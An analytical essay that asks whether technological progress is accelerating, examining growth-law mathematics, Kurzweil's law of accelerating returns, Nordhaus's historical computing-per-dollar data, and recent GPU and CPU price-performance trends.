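# Is technological progress accelerating? Computing per dollar, economic output and energy rate density as measures

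## What would it mean for technological progress to accelerate?

Accelerating change is the idea that technology improves at an ever faster pace. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil stated it as a law in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), which quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who spoke in the 1950s of the "ever accelerating progress of technology". Many forecasts of artificial intelligence and of the world economy rely on this idea. If progress has been speeding up for thousands of years, then anyone who assumes the next few decades will match the pace of the last few will underestimate future progress.

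The evidence comes mostly from three quantities. Computing per dollar, or price-performance, is the number of operations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware buys. Gross world product (GWP) is the inflation-adjusted value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. Energy rate density is the power flowing through a system divided by its mass, which can be calculated for a star, an animal or an engine.

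Computing per dollar, economic output and energy rate density have all risen enormously. Whether they have accelerated depends on what "accelerate" means, and writers use the word loosely. *Models of singularity extended abstract* (2011), a survey of the meanings of "technological singularity", lists accelerating change as "exponential or superexponential" growth, though the two patterns have very different consequences.

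### Rising, rising exponentially, accelerating

Suppose a quantity grows from 100 to 110 in a year. If it keeps adding ten a year, to 120 and then 130, its growth rate, the percentage by which it rises each year, falls from 10% to 9.1% and then to 8.3%. If it instead keeps growing by 10% a year, to 121 and then 133, its growth is exponential, with a constant rate and a constant doubling time of a little over seven years. If the rate itself rises, to 11% and then 12%, the quantity reaches 122 and then 137. This growth is superexponential, and its doubling time shortens. Only superexponential growth is acceleration in the sense that matters for the forecasts.

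Everyday speech uses "accelerating" less strictly. A quantity that starts at 100 and grows by 10% a year adds 10, then 11, then 12.1, so people who watch the yearly gains see acceleration, even though each doubling takes the same time. A forecaster can project such a quantity from its doubling time alone, as long as the doubling time holds. If the growth rate itself is rising, past rates understate future ones, and the forecast depends on how fast the rate rises.

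After three years, the imaginary series stand at 130, 133 and 137. A few percent of measurement error could hide those differences, so short records are weak evidence of whether progress is accelerating. Over longer periods, constant rates of improvement seem to be common, and progress at a constant rate can be very fast without accelerating. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites a dozen or so studies, beginning with Gordon Moore's 1965 observation about computer chips, as evidence that individual technologies improve at steady yearly rates over the long term.

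### The growth law and its exponent

Much of the argument about acceleration comes down to one short formula:

g = s·y^B

Here y is the size of the quantity, g is its growth rate, and s and B are constants. B measures how strongly the growth rate responds to size. If B is 0, g equals s at every size, so growth is exponential. If B is below 0, the growth rate falls as the quantity gets larger. If B is above 0, the growth rate rises. Each doubling of y then multiplies it by 2^B, so each doubling takes only 2^−B times as long as the one before.

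David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a version of this law with random shocks to estimates of GWP since 10,000 BCE and found a B of 0.55. At that value, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next three take 683, 467 and 319. The durations of infinitely many doublings sum to 1,000/(1 − 0.683), or about 3,155 years. After ten doublings, the quantity is 1,024 times its original size and about 70 of those years remain. After twenty, it is about a million times its original size and about a year and a half remains.

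Growth of this kind is hyperbolic. Solving the growth law gives y = [sB(T − t)]^(−1/B), where t is the current date and T is the singularity date, the date at which the formula becomes infinite.

No real quantity becomes infinite, so a singularity date is a property of the formula and not in itself a forecast of an event. In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the formula to 2,000 years of world population data and got a singularity date of Friday, November 13, 2026. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, interprets the choice of day as a joke. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, eight years after the paper, and had fallen by half by 2020.

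With a small B, the model still reaches infinity, but later. If B is 0.1, each doubling takes 93% as long as the last, and the example above reaches infinity after about 14,900 years instead of 3,155. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, similarly concluded that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth in economic and other growth models.

Von Foerster's group gave a reason to expect the growth rate to depend on population size. Two towns that each grow by 1% a year also grow by 1% when counted together, so exponential growth requires no contact between them, but a growth rate that depends on their total population does. People in a larger population can copy more inventions from one another, which raises B, but they also compete for the same land, which lowers it.

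Superexponential growth can also go on forever without reaching infinity. In double-exponential growth, the growth rate itself rises exponentially over time. Suppose it starts at 1% a year and doubles every century. The quantity then doubles about twice in the first century, four times in the second and eight times in the third, but the number of doublings before any given date is finite. Each doubling of the quantity adds a fixed amount to the growth rate, whereas under the hyperbolic law each doubling multiplies the growth rate by a fixed factor, which is why hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date, called a singularity.

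An S-curve rises slowly at first, then faster, and then levels off at a ceiling. In the most common version, the logistic curve, the absolute gain in each period increases at first, but the percentage growth rate is highest at the start and falls toward zero. An S-curve can therefore look like acceleration on a graph with a linear scale even while its growth rate is declining.

### How to read the two kinds of logarithmic plot

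On an ordinary vertical axis, almost any quantity that has grown a great deal looks nearly flat and then rises steeply, even if its growth rate was constant. A logarithmic axis avoids this because equal distances on it represent equal multiplications. Kurzweil gives the example of the early internet, which grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes over two years in the 1980s, when hardly anyone outside noticed. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million in the same length of time, and the effect was conspicuous. Both are fourfold increases, so they have the same height on a logarithmic axis. The slope of a line on such a plot is the growth rate, so acceleration appears as an upward bend.

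To recognize hyperbolic growth, analysts plot the quantity against the time left before a chosen date, with both axes logarithmic. In Roodman's plot of GWP, the points 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before 2047 are equally spaced. If the chosen date is the singularity date, hyperbolic growth appears as a straight line with a steepness of 1/B. At B = 0.55, the quantity multiplies by about 66 with every tenfold cut in the time left. Every other pattern has a finite value on the chosen date, so its line flattens as that date approaches.

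| Pattern | Growth rate | Logarithmic vertical axis | Both axes logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same gain every year | Falls | Bends toward the horizontal | Flattens near the chosen date |
| Exponential | Constant | Straight line | Flattens near the chosen date |
| Double-exponential | Rises exponentially with time | Bends upward, never vertical | Flattens near the chosen date |
| Hyperbolic | Rises as a power of size | Bends upward until vertical at the singularity date | Straight line |
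| S-curve (logistic) | Falls to zero | Straight at first, then level | Flattens near the chosen date or earlier |

There is reason to be somewhat suspicious of a straight line on the doubly logarithmic plot. The analyst picks the date from which the plot counts back, and Roodman took his, 2047, from the fitted model. The scale also gives the 9,000 years between 10,000 and 1,000 years before that date as much room as the 90 years between 100 and 10 years before it. The agricultural and industrial revolutions then look like what Roodman calls "gentle ripples".

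The upward-bending curves are also hard to tell from one another. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) fitted several formulas to six long series on data storage, data transmission and computing. They could reject plain exponential growth for all six, but could not choose between a hyperbolic curve, a double exponential and a pair of exponential segments with a kink where the rate jumps. The fitted curves nearly coincide over the years with data but diverge widely when extended a few decades further. We can therefore know that something has accelerated without knowing whether its formula contains a singularity date.

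### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil introduced the law in the book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and set it out at length in the 2001 essay. It applies to any evolutionary process, which for him includes both life and technology. Each stage of evolution produces more capable methods that the next stage uses, so the "rate of progress of an evolutionary process increases exponentially over time".

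Taken alone, that sentence would be true of plain exponential growth, whose yearly gains also increase exponentially. But Kurzweil means "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. His main evidence is a chart of computing per dollar over the twentieth century. He finds the same acceleration in the shrinking gaps between milestones from the first cells to the World Wide Web.

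Kurzweil's law explains growth as a succession of paradigms, by which he means particular methods of solving a problem, such as shrinking the transistors on a flat chip. Each paradigm grows exponentially until its potential is used up, and then a new one replaces it. *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (Kurzweil, 2004) describes each paradigm as an S-curve and overall growth as a "cascade of S-curves". The new method is usually already in use in some niche before the old one reaches its limit. For example, by the time engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes without losing the vacuum, around 1960, transistors already had a strong market in portable radios.

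Joining S-curves end to end does not by itself produce acceleration, as particle accelerators show. *Big and Small* (2010) recounts that, from 1930 on, each accelerator technology raised the attainable energy exponentially up to a ceiling, and then another technology replaced it. The envelope of all these curves is a plain exponential, with energy rising ten-billion-fold in 60 years, or doubling every 1.8 years. The chain accelerates only if something makes the later curves steeper than the earlier ones.

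In Kurzweil's model, growth is faster than exponential only because spending on computers also grows. He assumes that computing power per dollar is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and that computing power in turn adds to this knowledge. These assumptions alone produce exponential growth, which he calls a "regular Moore's Law". He then lets spending on computers grow exponentially too, so that each year more machines, as well as better ones, contribute to knowledge. These equations lead to double-exponential growth. The essay's final formula, read literally, gives slower growth than that, because its growth rate rises only linearly. If spending levels off, the growth rate stops rising, even if new paradigms keep arriving on time.

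Kurzweil's law has no date at which growth becomes infinite. By "the Singularity" he means a period of change so fast that it breaks the continuity of human history, and he says explicitly that growth rates stay finite throughout. Nagy and colleagues note that some equations in his 2005 book also have hyperbolic solutions, which do become infinite, but that he rejected those in favor of the double exponential.

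### What a measure of progress needs

Kurzweil estimates that the twenty-first century will bring some 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate, compared with about 25 for the whole of the twentieth century. These figures are hard to check because a "year of progress" is not a unit of any measurable quantity. An argument about acceleration has to use quantities that people can measure, and only some of those are suitable.

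A measure of progress has to keep the same meaning while the technology changes. The number of transistors on a chip fails this test because machines made of gears or relays have no transistors, and Kurzweil prefers speed per unit of cost largely for this reason. Magee (2007), an engineer at MIT, recommends measuring how well a device performs its function as a ratio of output to input, such as watts per kilogram or bits per second per dollar. The latter applies equally to copper and optical cables. Tonnages are less helpful. Crawford (2021) proposed a set of broad consumption figures as a gauge of progress but conceded that they miss quality, because a ton of metal or plastic goods today may be far better than a ton from fifty years ago.

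The data must also cover the period the claim is about. Kurzweil's computing record begins with the mechanical tabulators of the 1890 US census, so it cannot support a claim about the last ten thousand years. Estimates of GWP reach back that far. But because most people lived close to subsistence until 1800, the older figures are largely population estimates multiplied by a nearly constant income.

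Finally, a rise in the measure should mean that technology can do more. Energy rate density meets this requirement least well, because it is higher for an engine that wastes fuel than for an efficient engine of the same weight and useful output. GWP covers every industry, but it would also double if the population doubled and technology stayed the same. Computing per dollar is the most directly linked to capability, but only in one field. *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (Koh and Magee, 2008) found that information technologies improve faster than energy technologies, so even a perfect record of computing per dollar could not represent technology as a whole.

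## Did computing per dollar grow faster and faster during the twentieth century?

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, assembled the most carefully documented record of computing per dollar. He first published it as a working paper, *The Progress of Computing* (2001). Its 2002 revision covers 187 devices, and the final article, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), covers 253, from clerks with pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006. Kurzweil and the computer scientist Hans Moravec charted roughly the same history. All three found enormous growth, but Kurzweil and Moravec saw it speeding up throughout the century, while Nordhaus found very little growth before the Second World War and very fast but uneven growth afterward.

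### How Nordhaus built the series

To compare clerks, adding machines and microprocessors, Nordhaus measured their computing power relative to the speed of hand calculation. A person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds has one unit of computing power.

For the earliest machines, often the only known measure of performance is how long an addition takes. To convert arithmetic speed into units, Nordhaus used a formula of Moravec's for the information a machine delivers per second:

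power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8]

Memory and word length (the size of the numbers a machine handles) are measured in bits, and times in seconds. The formula assumes seven additions for every multiplication. The clerk's average operation takes (7 × 7 + 80)/8, or about 16 seconds. With a five-digit word (16.6 bits) and a single digit held in memory (3.3 bits), the numerator also comes to about 16, so the clerk's power is one.

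Arithmetic speed is a poor measure of an electronic computer's performance, because the computer also spends time reading data and printing results. For machines from the Second World War until about 1975, Nordhaus used an index that Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation devised in the 1960s. More memory and longer words raise the index, and slow input and output lower it. Knight calibrated it on the mix of operations in 100 scientific problems and nine commercial programs. For later machines, Nordhaus used benchmarks, which are standard sets of programs timed on each computer. The benchmark for the newest machines includes file compression, chess, face recognition and a problem in particle physics.

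Each benchmark has its own units, so a series that spans several of them needs reference machines. One is the VAX 11/780, a 1977 minicomputer that by convention runs at one million instructions per second (MIPS). Nordhaus rated it at about 150 million clerks, so a computer that runs a benchmark ten times as fast rates at about 1.5 billion clerks.

An error in any link of such a chain carries over to every later machine. As a check, Nordhaus had a colleague time a Dell computer on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. Moravec's formula, applied directly to those times, put the Dell at the equivalent of 470 billion clerks. The chain of benchmarks had put it at 410 billion, which is very close for a comparison across eleven orders of magnitude.

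Nordhaus then compared costs per hour of use, because a clerk has no purchase price. At one unit per second, a million units of hand calculation take 278 hours, which Nordhaus estimated would cost $458 in wages, in 2006 dollars. For a machine, he charged 10% of the price per year for interest and 10% for depreciation, spread the total over 2,000 hours of use a year, and added running costs. A $10,000 machine thus costs $1 an hour before running costs. He then adjusted for inflation using the price index for US gross domestic product.

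Speed can rise much more than computing per dollar. In Nordhaus's 2002 data, ENIAC, the American electronic computer of 1946, was about 40,000 times as fast as a clerk. But it cost $487,000, so its cost per operation was only about 250 times lower than the clerk's.

### Growth by decade

From 1850 to 2006, computing per dollar rose by a factor of 7.1 trillion. That is about 43 doublings, or one every 3.7 years on average. The gain was a factor of 73 trillion when measured against wages instead of prices, because wages rose about ten times as much as prices.

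Hardly any of this growth happened before 1940. Nordhaus estimated that the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s had perhaps ten times the capability of a skilled clerk, which is a little over three doublings. To measure the pace in each period, he fitted a line to the logarithm of cost and let its slope change once a decade. The dates of these changes differ by five years between the 2002 and 2007 versions. The table shows the 2007 article's logarithmic rates converted to ordinary yearly growth.

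| Period (2002 version) | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period (2007 version) | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1850–1940 | −1.5% | None | 1850–1945 | 0.6% | About 115 years |
| 1940–1950 | 67% | 1.4 years | 1945–1955 | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 1950–1960 | 59% | 1.5 years | 1955–1965 | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 1960–1970 | 30% | 2.6 years | 1965–1975 | 44% | 1.9 years |
| 1970–1980 | 29% | 2.7 years | 1975–1985 | 24% | 3.2 years |
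| 1980–1990 | 70% | 1.3 years | 1985–1995 | 110% | 0.9 years |
| 1990–2001 | 80% | 1.2 years | 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 years |

Neither of the prewar rates is statistically distinguishable from zero. When Nordhaus instead compared the typical machine of each era, he found that the cost of computing fell by about 1 to 4% a year before the war, which was probably close to productivity growth in the whole economy.

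After the war, growth in computing per dollar slowed for a while and then picked up. In the 2002 version, the growth rate fell by half in the 1960s and recovered in the 1980s. In the 2007 version, it slowed in three successive steps until 1985. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown. Computers still became much cheaper in those years, and the representative computers of 1980 cost about a twentieth as much as those of 1970. They were only about a third as fast, because the first personal computers had joined the sample.

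Some of the smaller differences between decades may come from the choice of benchmark. Between 1992 and 2002, performance per dollar grew by 86% a year on Nordhaus's measure but by 68% a year on WorldBench, a benchmark that uses ordinary desktop programs. Over ten years, those rates compound to a 490-fold gain and a 180-fold gain. The apparent slowdown after 1995 could therefore be an artifact. The slump before 1985 is too large to dismiss so easily, and it appears in both versions.

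### Operations that no earlier machine could perform

A more basic difficulty is that the tasks changed. Herman Hollerith's tabulator, which the US Census Bureau used in 1890, could only count punched cards. Many other early machines could not multiply, so Nordhaus assumed that their operators multiplied by repeated addition. A clerk in 1900 could not run a flight simulator at any price, so that task has no meaningful cost for that year.

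The measured gain therefore depends on which tasks we count. When Nordhaus counted only additions, he got nearly the same growth as with his full index. Counting only modern tasks would give faster growth, because those tasks were impossible for most of the period. He concluded that his index, if anything, understates progress.

Prices have a similar problem, because a modern computer does much more than compute. In late 2005, the processor in one Dell desktop sold for $218 and the whole machine for $809. The rest of the price covered the disk drive, software, case and so on. If computation accounted for 100% of a computer's price in 1965 but 25% in 2005, its real price fell by 48% a year rather than 45%, which is a small correction.

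Kurzweil changed the unit of computation for his projections from 2000 on. They count the simple calculations needed to simulate connections between neurons, which he considered at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. He estimated that the switch is equivalent to about six years of progress. It does not affect his twentieth-century data, but it makes his projected curve higher than it would be with the old unit.

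### Moravec's and Kurzweil's curves

Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, plotted the MIPS per $1,000 of 150 computers from 1900 to 1997 on a logarithmic chart, and the points bend upward. He found a thousandfold improvement over manual methods from 1900 to 1940, a millionfold improvement from 1940 to 1980, and about a thousandfold improvement per decade since then. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings and a millionfold gain about twenty, so computing per dollar doubled about every four years before 1940, every two years from 1940 to 1980, and every year after that.

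Kurzweil's chart shows calculations per second per $1,000 for 49 "famous" machines. He found that computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. To these points he fitted a double exponential:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula gives a doubling time of 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000. The growth rate, measured on a logarithmic scale, doubles every 57 years.

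Kurzweil offered a further argument for this kind of curve in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He reasoned that a network with n users has a value proportional to n × log(n), since each new user makes it somewhat more valuable to all the others. If knowledge benefits from the same effect, its growth rate rises with the logarithm of its size, and it grows as a double exponential. This shows that a plausible mechanism could produce the curve, but whether computing followed it has to be checked against the data.

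The two charts are not fully independent. *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, the source list for the version of the chart in Kurzweil's 2005 book, includes Moravec's data along with popular histories and web timelines. Jim Gray, a database researcher at Microsoft, also drew on Moravec, along with two others, in *What Next?* (1999). He saw three straight segments, with doubling times of seven years before transistors, 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985 and one year after that.

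Moravec, Kurzweil and Gray agree fairly well that computing per dollar doubled about once a year in the 1990s, and Nordhaus's figures for that decade are similar. They disagree badly about the early decades. Their estimates of the doubling time then are three, four and seven years, which amount to gains of about 10,000-fold, 1,000-fold and 50-fold over forty years. Nordhaus found a gain of at most tenfold before 1940.

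Part of the disagreement comes from where each author drew the boundaries between periods. Kurzweil's first period runs from 1910 to 1950, so it includes the first electronic computers. In Nordhaus's 2002 data, the cost per operation of the Cambridge computer EDSAC of 1949 was about 300 times lower than that of a Burroughs adding machine of 1905. Averaged over those 44 years, that is a doubling roughly every five years. But a Marchant desk calculator of 1935 had a higher cost per operation than the Burroughs, so among these three machines the entire gain came in the last 14 years. Averaging over 1910–1950 makes that jump look like steady growth.

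The choice of period cannot explain Moravec's thousandfold gain, which he dated to before 1940. Nordhaus started from Moravec's data, but found little documentation and some errors, so he went back to original sources. A thousandfold rise in computing per dollar before 1940 would suggest that growth sped up gradually over the century, while a tenfold rise would suggest that it sped up abruptly in the 1940s.

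### Why the early points are weak

Few calculating machines existed for most of the period before electronics. Nordhaus estimated that manufacturers had produced fewer than 1,000 mechanical calculators by 1880. He and an assistant found performance data on 32 technologies from before 1940, but considered the performance and price data reasonably reliable for only 12. Estimates of a single early machine's speed differed by up to a factor of three.

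The operator's skill also mattered. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a Japanese abacus champion took an average of 75 seconds to add 50 numbers, while the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in Japan took 120. The result implies that an abacus is about four and a half times as fast as pencil and paper. Yet the lowest grade of Japanese abacus license in the 1950s required a speed only about 10% faster than pencil and paper. Either figure is defensible, and the difference between them is a large part of the prewar gain.

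Price data are often less reliable. Most of the first computers were one-off projects that nobody sold, so their listed prices are rough estimates of what they cost to build. Nordhaus's 2002 appendix lists $100,000 for Colossus, the British code-breaking machine of 1943, and $200,000 for the Harvard Mark I of 1944. By these figures, the cost per operation was about 130 times lower on Colossus than on the Mark I, which was finished a year later. For commercial computers, the usual source is Knight's data on 225 machines from 1944 to 1963 and 63 from 1963 to 1967. *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016) explains that these data record how many seconds of computer time a dollar would rent, since most users rented. A rental charge is a real market price, but it is not the same measure as the cost of building a prototype.

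The data are so scattered that an author could report either progress or decline since 1900, depending on which machine they picked for 1919. In Nordhaus's 2002 data for that year, the Victor Model 110, a small adding machine, cost a third as much per operation as a clerk, while an IBM tabulator cost more than eight times as much as a clerk.

Choosing famous machines makes this worse, because historians remember ambitious prototypes better than office equipment. In Nordhaus's data, the Zuse Z1 of 1938 and the Bell Labs Model I of 1939 both cost more per operation than a clerk with a pencil, while the Marchant, an office calculator, cost less. A curve drawn through the prototypes therefore starts too low and rises too steeply once computers become commercial products.

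Kurzweil's fitted formula may have this problem. It puts 1905 hardware at one calculation every 11 or 12 hours per $1,000. The Burroughs adding machine of that year cost about $5,600 in 1996 dollars and could do an addition every three seconds or so, or one every 19 seconds per $1,000. The formula does not reach that level until about 1940. If an addition counts as a calculation, all the growth in the formula between 1905 and 1940 disappears, in line with what Nordhaus found. The gap is smaller if Kurzweil's "calculation" equals many additions, but it closes only if each calculation equals about 2,000 additions.

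One way to avoid hand-picking machines is to keep only record holders, those that outperform every earlier machine. This method is also biased. A historian who finds three machines from 1910 and fifty from 1990 will probably miss the best machine of 1910 and come much closer to the best of 1990. The curve of records then rises more than the technology did.

### One long bend or one break?

Nagy and colleagues made the most careful statistical attempt to determine the shape of the curve. They used the six data series from Koh and Magee, who had fitted a plain exponential to each. Two of the series measure computing speed and computing speed per 2004 dollar. Five go back to the nineteenth century. All six contain only record holders.

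Their main test estimates B, the exponent in the growth law g = s·y^B, from the data. They also allowed for persistent deviations from the trend, in which a record that is ahead of the curve one year tends to be followed by others that are ahead too. Ordinary regression treats each point as independent evidence, so it can make a trend look more certain than it is. Even with this allowance, B was above zero by a statistically significant amount in all six series. The fitted curves have singularity dates, but the margins of error are too wide for the dates to be useful.

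This result rules out a single constant growth rate for the whole period. It does not show that growth accelerated continuously, because a smooth upward curve would also fit better than a straight line if growth had switched once from one constant rate to a higher one. Nagy and colleagues therefore also fitted two straight lines with different slopes, estimating the year of the change from the data.

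The comparison of the candidates used the Bayesian information criterion, a score that improves with a closer fit and worsens with each adjustable number in the formula. The two-line pattern had the best score of the superexponential candidates in five of the six series, despite having the most adjustable numbers. Kurzweil's double exponential scored worse than the hyperbolic curve in four of the six. The margins were too small for a firm ranking.

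Nagy and colleagues were wary of the two-line pattern because allowing one change of trend leaves no principled reason to refuse a second or a third, and they expected such a model to predict poorly. They also declined to interpret the changes of trend as technological revolutions. Their caution is generally sound, but for computing there is independent evidence of a break. Nordhaus's statistical test put the most likely date at 1944, although it could not clearly distinguish that year from its neighbors. Around then, engineers moved from gears and relays to electronics and worked out the stored-program design that computers still use, so a historian who had never seen the price data would choose about the same date.

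The decades after the break are the best test of continuous acceleration, and they do not support it very well. If growth had been speeding up all along, each doubling time in Nordhaus's table would be shorter than the last. In the 2007 version, the doubling times lengthen from 1.5 years to 3.2 over four decades, then fall to 0.9 and rise slightly. Kurzweil's formula gives 2.2 years for 1950 and 1.5 years for 1980, so it underestimates how fast computing improved just after the war and greatly overestimates it around 1980.

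The postwar data still show some acceleration. Nordhaus found that computing per dollar doubled about every 1.9 years from 1945 to 1980 and about every 1.1 years after that, and his tests detected a second upward break in the 1980s. Kurzweil's theory of successive paradigms does not easily explain this speedup. Nordhaus points out that the gains of the previous three decades came from one basic technology, stored-program machines with microprocessors descended from an Intel chip of 1971. The decade of slowest growth came soon after that chip appeared, and the fastest came a decade later, with no change of paradigm in between.

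Computing per dollar grew much faster at the end of the twentieth century than at the beginning, but most of the change in pace happened within a few years in the 1940s. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* lists Nordhaus's 2007 article among the evidence for constant rates of improvement. A constant rate is a defensible rough description of the electronic era, but not of the full record, which includes the change in the 1940s.

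The two readings lead to different forecasts. If the growth rate changed only at one or two breaks during the century, computing per dollar should have kept doubling about every year after 2000, unless another break occurred. Under Kurzweil's formula, the doubling time keeps shrinking, to about 11 months by 2020 and eight months by 2050.

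## Has computing per dollar kept accelerating since 2000?

Computing per dollar has grown more slowly since 2000 than either reading implied. It still rises quickly on AI chips, doubling about every two years, but takes much longer to double on ordinary processors. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of AI chips, covering 102 processors that the American company NVIDIA released from 2007 to 2025. These are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to draw images for video games. A GPU does the same simple calculation on many numbers at once, and training an AI model consists mostly of such calculations.

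Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to each characteristic of the chips. Peak performance doubled every 1.43 years for 16-bit numbers and every 1.67 years for 32-bit numbers. Numbers with more bits are more precise but need more circuitry and memory. For 64-bit numbers, which scientists use for high-precision simulations, the doubling time was 2.05 years on chips with many 64-bit units and 3.79 years on chips with few. Launch prices doubled every 5.03 years.

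Rising prices cancel part of the gain in performance. At 16 bits, performance doubled every 1.43 years, or 0.70 times a year, and price doubled every 5.03 years, or 0.20 times a year. The difference is 0.50 doublings a year, so performance per dollar doubled every two years. At 32 bits, the same subtraction gives 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40, or a doubling every 2.5 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues also fitted performance per dollar directly and got nearly identical results, although they found prices for only 68 of the chips.

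The prices were not adjusted for inflation. If inflation averaged 2.5% a year, 16-bit performance per dollar grew by about 44% a year instead of 41%, and doubled every 1.9 years instead of every 2.0. A bigger limitation is that an exponential fit gives only the average growth rate, so it cannot show whether growth sped up or slowed down.

### Which operations count?

NVIDIA's chips had no fast 16-bit circuits before 2016, so the 16-bit series uses 32-bit performance for the earlier years. Some of the growth in the series therefore comes from the switch to 16-bit numbers. In 2017, NVIDIA added tensor cores, circuits that only multiply and add matrices. Together, the two changes made 16-bit calculations about ten times as fast.

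The gain is real for neural networks, which spend most of their time multiplying matrices and tolerate low precision. A program that needs other operations or higher precision gains much less. Starting in 2020, even the 32-bit series benefits from tensor cores, whose 32-bit format is less precise than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

The 64-bit performance of NVIDIA's chips has fallen since it peaked with the H100 in 2022, as the company has given the space to less precise formats. Scientists who need 64-bit arithmetic can buy from its competitor AMD, whose top chip of 2025 is 63 times as fast at it as NVIDIA's.

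Since 2020, tensor cores have also been able to exploit sparsity, the presence of many zeros in a matrix. If at least two of every four consecutive numbers are zero, the chip can skip them and work up to twice as fast. Counting this speedup raises the growth of 16-bit performance per dollar from 41% to 50% a year, but only some AI models can use it.

A chip also reaches its peak performance only if data arrives fast enough. In 2007, NVIDIA's top chip could do about 4.5 operations for every byte it fetched from memory. By 2025, the figure was close to 300, so a program has to reuse each byte hundreds of times to keep the chip busy. Per dollar, memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between memory and processor) grew by only 8% a year.

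| NVIDIA datacenter chips, 2007–2025 | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth per year, per dollar | Doubling time, per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 62% | 1.4 years | 41% | 2.0 years |
| 16-bit with sparsity | 73% | 1.3 years | 50% | 1.7 years |
| 32-bit | 51% | 1.7 years | 31% | 2.5 years |
| 32-bit with sparsity | 61% | 1.5 years | 40% | 2.1 years |
| 64-bit, chips with few 64-bit units | 20% | 3.8 years | 5% | 14 years |
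| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 years | 8% | 9 years |

Counting operations can also understate progress. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, reports on an index of how well hardware runs AI agents, which accounts for memory and communication between chips. Its paper *Our latest work* (2026) found that capacity on this index grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

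The version of "Huang's law" that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented in 2024 is misleading because it mixes different measures. It shows AI performance rising about a thousandfold in eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 of 2016 to 20,000 trillion on the B200 of 2024, which is a doubling every 0.8 years. The first figure counts 16-bit operations, while the second counts 4-bit operations with sparsity. Going from 16 bits to 4 typically quadruples speed and sparsity doubles it, so a factor of about eight comes from the change of unit.

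The remaining gain is about 130-fold, or a doubling every 1.1 years. This figure includes gains from the introduction of tensor cores and from the B200's use of two pieces of silicon instead of one, and it is not adjusted for price. Del Sozzo and colleagues object most strongly to using Huang's law for forecasts, because number formats cannot keep shrinking. A 4-bit format can be halved only twice before it reaches a single bit.

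Researchers who agree about the hardware can still calculate different growth rates. Rahman's analysis for Epoch AI, *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that performance at 16 bits grew 36% a year, while Del Sozzo and colleagues found 62%. Rahman included many kinds of chips and treated tensor cores as a separate improvement. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that tensor cores and ordinary cores should be counted together because they compete for space on the same chip. The estimates for performance per dollar are closer, at 30% a year for Rahman and 41% for Del Sozzo and colleagues.

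### Which price?

Launch prices for datacenter chips are somewhat theoretical because NVIDIA usually announces no retail price for its top models and large customers negotiate. Epoch AI instead estimated what buyers paid, using reported transactions, statements by executives and the value of orders. It estimates that the H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. A buyer in 2025 got about 15% more computing per dollar from the same chip, before adjusting for inflation. A series based on launch prices does not include this gain.

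Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own datacenters, so Epoch AI priced those chips at what the companies pay their manufacturers. At those prices, Google's TPU v6e gives almost six times as much performance per dollar as an H100. An outside customer would probably pay much more for the TPU.

The results also depend on what the price covers. An older series from Epoch AI divides the price of a complete eight-GPU server by eight. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts only the purchase price of the chip and leaves out electricity and cooling. Nordhaus included running costs. Including them for GPUs would probably make progress look somewhat faster, because NVIDIA's chips have improved more per watt than per dollar.

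Rental prices include running costs, but they also depend on competition. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) tracked what Amazon charged British customers for two popular classes of cloud computer and adjusted for performance. The adjusted price fell fastest in late 2013, when a competitor entered the market.

### A slowdown after 2005

Coyle and Hampton set out mainly to extend Nordhaus's record to 2022. For central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers, they used benchmarks made up of real programs, including weather forecasting, video compression and chess. They matched the scores to chip prices and, like Nordhaus, let the trend change slope at fixed dates. They report rates in base-10 logarithms, which the table below converts to ordinary growth rates. Nordhaus priced whole computers, so his row is only roughly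 comparable.

| Period | What the series measures | Growth per year, per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2006 | Whole computers (Nordhaus) | 84% | 1.1 years |
| 2000–2005 | CPUs (Coyle and Hampton) | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 2005–2015 | CPUs (Coyle and Hampton) | 23% | 3.4 years |
| 2015–2022 | CPUs (Coyle and Hampton) | 3% | 21 years |
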